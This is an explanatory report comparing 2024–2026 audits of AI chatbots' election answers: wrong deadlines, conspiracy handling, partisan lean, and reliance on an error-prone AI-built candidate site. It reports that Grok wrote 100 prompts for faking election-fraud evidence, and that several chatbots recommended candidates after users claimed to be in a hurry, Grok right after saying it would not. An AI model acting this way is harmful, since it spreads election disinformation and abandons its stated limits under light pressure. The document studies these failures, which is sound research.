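In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions that voters might ask to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the test. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that the experts rated 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers inaccurate, while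 the rate for Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral was above 60%.

Some of these errors could have kept people from voting. Four of the five models gave Nevadans a registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state had introduced same-day registration in 2019. Every reviewer found all five models' answers accurate on only one question, which came from a user who worried that the 2020 election had been stolen.

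Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had reached Llama 2 through an API, the interface programmers use to send questions straight to a model, whereas the public used a product called Meta AI. The complaint had some merit, because companies add links and warnings to their own apps that don't appear through the API. But other developers build apps on these APIs, and their users don't get those safeguards either.

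For *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) used ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity as the public would, asking each 100 questions between 24 June and 3 July, in the last days of the UK election campaign. ChatGPT was correct 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%. Perplexity also gave more entirely wrong answers (13, against ChatGPT's 8), because more of ChatGPT's failures were only partial. Gemini declined to answer 90 questions and got two of the other ten wrong.

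The two audits used different methods, so the difference in their results doesn't mean that chatbots improved greatly in five months. Simon and colleagues marked an answer correct if its main point was right, even if a smaller detail was wrong. They also tested different products and asked about one national election rather than the rules of many US states.

### Voting procedure in 2026

The most detailed results for Grok come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online manipulation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni collected 2,400 answers from six models in June. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions for each of ten states, and asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against reference answers the team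 compiled from official sites.

Grok 4.3 answered 66% of the ordinary questions in English accurately and completely. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 64%. Grok's score is based on 99 of 150 answers, with a Wilson interval of about 58% to 73%, so its narrow lead over the bottom three could be due to chance. It was clearly behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Every model did worse in Spanish, and Grok's score fell by 10 points.

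Across the six models, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong and another 16% were incomplete. ISD treats the 12% as the share that could meaningfully mislead a voter. That looks too low under ISD's own coding rules, because "incomplete" includes answers that are correct at their core but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

Many errors involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona voters whose signature didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave an older deadline of five business days, which would have made a voter two days late. Every model also said, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled against this in 2025. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules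 had changed or were in dispute, so its error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but it can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Voters who have never heard of the rule can't ask about it directly, and only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting explained the signature check.

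In October, the Dewey Square Group audited seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and two Google search features, but not Grok. McQue reported the results for NPR the day before the midterms. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

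The 13.9% is close to ISD's 12% for outdated or wrong answers. The match is partly luck, because the two teams tested different sets of chatbots four months apart, but it suggests that roughly one in eight is a reasonable estimate of how many answers about procedure are outdated or wrong.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. The objection also applies to ISD, which used APIs for every model except Meta's. Still, the TurboVote banner that Claude's app shows next to answers about voting would not have corrected a wrong date.

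Global Witness reported little about voting procedure, so these audits neither confirm nor contradict its findings. They suggest that the false ballot deadlines of 2024 were an extreme case of a common problem.

### Conspiracy claims

On conspiracy claims, however, the 2026 results differ sharply from Global Witness's. ISD's leading questions assumed or hinted at something false, such as widespread voting by noncitizens or tampering with voting machines. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and affirmed it in 4 of 300. Grok refuted every claim. It was also the only model to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Gemini hedged in 18% of its answers and Muse Spark in 22%.

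ISD asked each question once and did not argue back, which is a less demanding test than repeated questioning. Brennan Center researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioned the chatbots' replies, as Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, explains in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every chatbot disputed every theory. Norden had expected them to give in, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

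The supporting detail was much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error, and a third had a broken link or a misleading citation. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A chatbot could therefore correctly reject a fraud claim but cite a page that no longer existed, which is unlikely to persuade someone who already suspects a cover-up.

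Grok has probably improved, since two studies with different methods found that it rejected the kind of claim it had repeated in 2024. But ISD did not test the version that replies to people on X, which told some users in November 2025 that Trump had won the 2020 election. Both studies also used familiar claims that fact-checkers have covered at length. When a rumour concerns a count still under way, a chatbot has far less to retrieve. Even so, Norden is fairly hopeful, because new allegations tend to repeat old themes.

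Grok did worse when Brennan Center researchers asked the chatbots to write 100 prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote all 100. In one run, its output included a note that some of the prompts could lead to civil unrest and that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

### Candidates and political lean

The most serious examples Global Witness found were insults and racist tropes about candidates. The 2026 audits focused on accuracy, slant and whether chatbots would recommend a candidate, so it is unclear how often Grok still produces such abuse.

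Forum AI, a start-up co-founded by Campbell Brown, Meta's former head of news partnerships, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts about current affairs. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at nearly 52%.

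AI judges did the scoring. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that the company adjusted them until they agreed with a bipartisan panel of experts 86% of the time. Disagreement on one judgement in seven could seriously distort a low error rate, such as ChatGPT's 9% across all topics, but it is much less likely to account for Grok's 52%. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

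Forum AI also found that Grok leaned right. Of the election answers that failed its neutrality check by leaning left or right, 76% of Grok's leaned right, while 90% of Gemini's, 92% of ChatGPT's and all of Claude's leaned left. These percentages cover only the slanted answers, not everything the chatbots said about elections.

In one pair of prompts, one stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, which is also a failure but not a partisan one. Claude and Gemini passed.

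The Washington Post's *AI politically biased* found instead that Grok, like most of the other models, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. Both findings can be true, because the newspaper looked at which side's arguments appeared in an answer, whereas Forum AI judged whether the answer as a whole was slanted. A chatbot can mention more arguments from the left and still side with the right on the questions where it takes a side. This would also fit the October test in which Grok had to choose between candidates and picked Republicans in 92% of races. Overall, Grok was probably the most right-leaning of the major chatbots in 2026, but how far it leaned depended on the task. The partisan hashtags of 2024 favored both sides, so they did not show this lean.

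NPR ran a small test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York. Reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative, and all five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, some saying the user was in a hurry, Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Grok did so just after telling the user, "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for." Gemini kept refusing. The lists matched each partisan's stated views, so the test is evidence of a weak safeguard rather than political slant.

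OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Both companies have a point that this is rare, but a refusal is a weak safeguard if it fails when the user claims to be in a hurry. SpaceX did not respond to NPR.

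### Why the rates run from 14% to 90%

Forum AI's main finding was that 90% of election answers were flawed, more than six times the rate NPR reported. Most of the gap exists because the studies asked different questions and counted failures differently.

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, in Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
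| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedure, in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI, in The Star | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Conspiracy claims | An inaccuracy or a bad citation | About 50% |
| Angwin and colleagues | Voters' questions in early 2024 | Most raters judged the answer inaccurate | 51% |
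| Forum AI | Elections | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

The rate a study reports depends on which flaws it counts, and adding criteria can raise the combined rate but not lower it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 10 contain a false fact and 30 cite a poor source, including 5 that do both. A study that counts only false facts would correctly report 10%, while one that counts either flaw would correctly report 35% (10 + 30 − 5, so that the 5 answers with both flaws are counted once).

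In the Brennan Center's results, a third of responses had a factual error, a third had a bad citation and half had at least one of the two, so about one in six had both.

Forum AI's 90% is harder to break down by type of fault. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited foreign state-controlled media. Even if no answer had two faults, adding these to the 36% with factual errors gives only about 75%. Answers about elections must therefore have been much more slanted or worse sourced than the average, or Forum AI's standard for sources excludes more than state media. Either way, the 90% is a poor guide to how many voters would come away with a false belief, and the 36% is a better one.

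Error rates also depend on whether omissions count as errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district in 48% of the more than 3,000 guides. Wilkins (2026) calls this an error rate in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* and adds that 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. So about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district, 41% named the right one and the rest named none. A guide that names no district is unhelpful, but it doesn't lead voters to research the wrong race.

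Scores also depend on the format of the question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots, including Grok 4, about that day's BBC news. The best scored over 90% when they could choose from a list of answers, but lost 11% to 13% when they had to write their own, as they usually must when voters ask them questions.

### The Ballot Brief

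Much of the concern about Grok in 2024 was that it drew on posts from X. In ISD's audit, Grok never cited X, and social media made up only 0.2% of its citations on voting procedure. ISD used the API, so the Grok built into X may behave differently. By October, though, other chatbots were relying on a weak source unrelated to X.

Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, set up the Ballot Brief, a website of candidate profiles, to save voters from hunting for information. He used AI agents to compile the profiles from the web, and he wanted chatbots as well as people to read them. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established guides from non-profits, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief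 in the newspaper's second round of tests.

The site had many mistakes. It merged two California candidates called Robert Garcia into one profile, and it said Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had supported a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about Husted. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about political slant because Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform that Werdmuller describes as far-right. The mistakes the newspaper listed look careless rather than partisan.

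The Ballot Brief was one of three small, AI-built sites that chatbots often cited. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that AI generated 16% of the sources the chatbots cited.

ISD had found better sourcing in June, when government sites supplied 60% of the citations on voting procedure. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Election offices publish deadlines and ID rules, but they don't usually compare candidates' records, and a site that profiles every candidate can fill that gap within months. The official data that OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to use did not prevent serious errors in the voter guides. Excluding X posts from the search results would not have removed the Ballot Brief.
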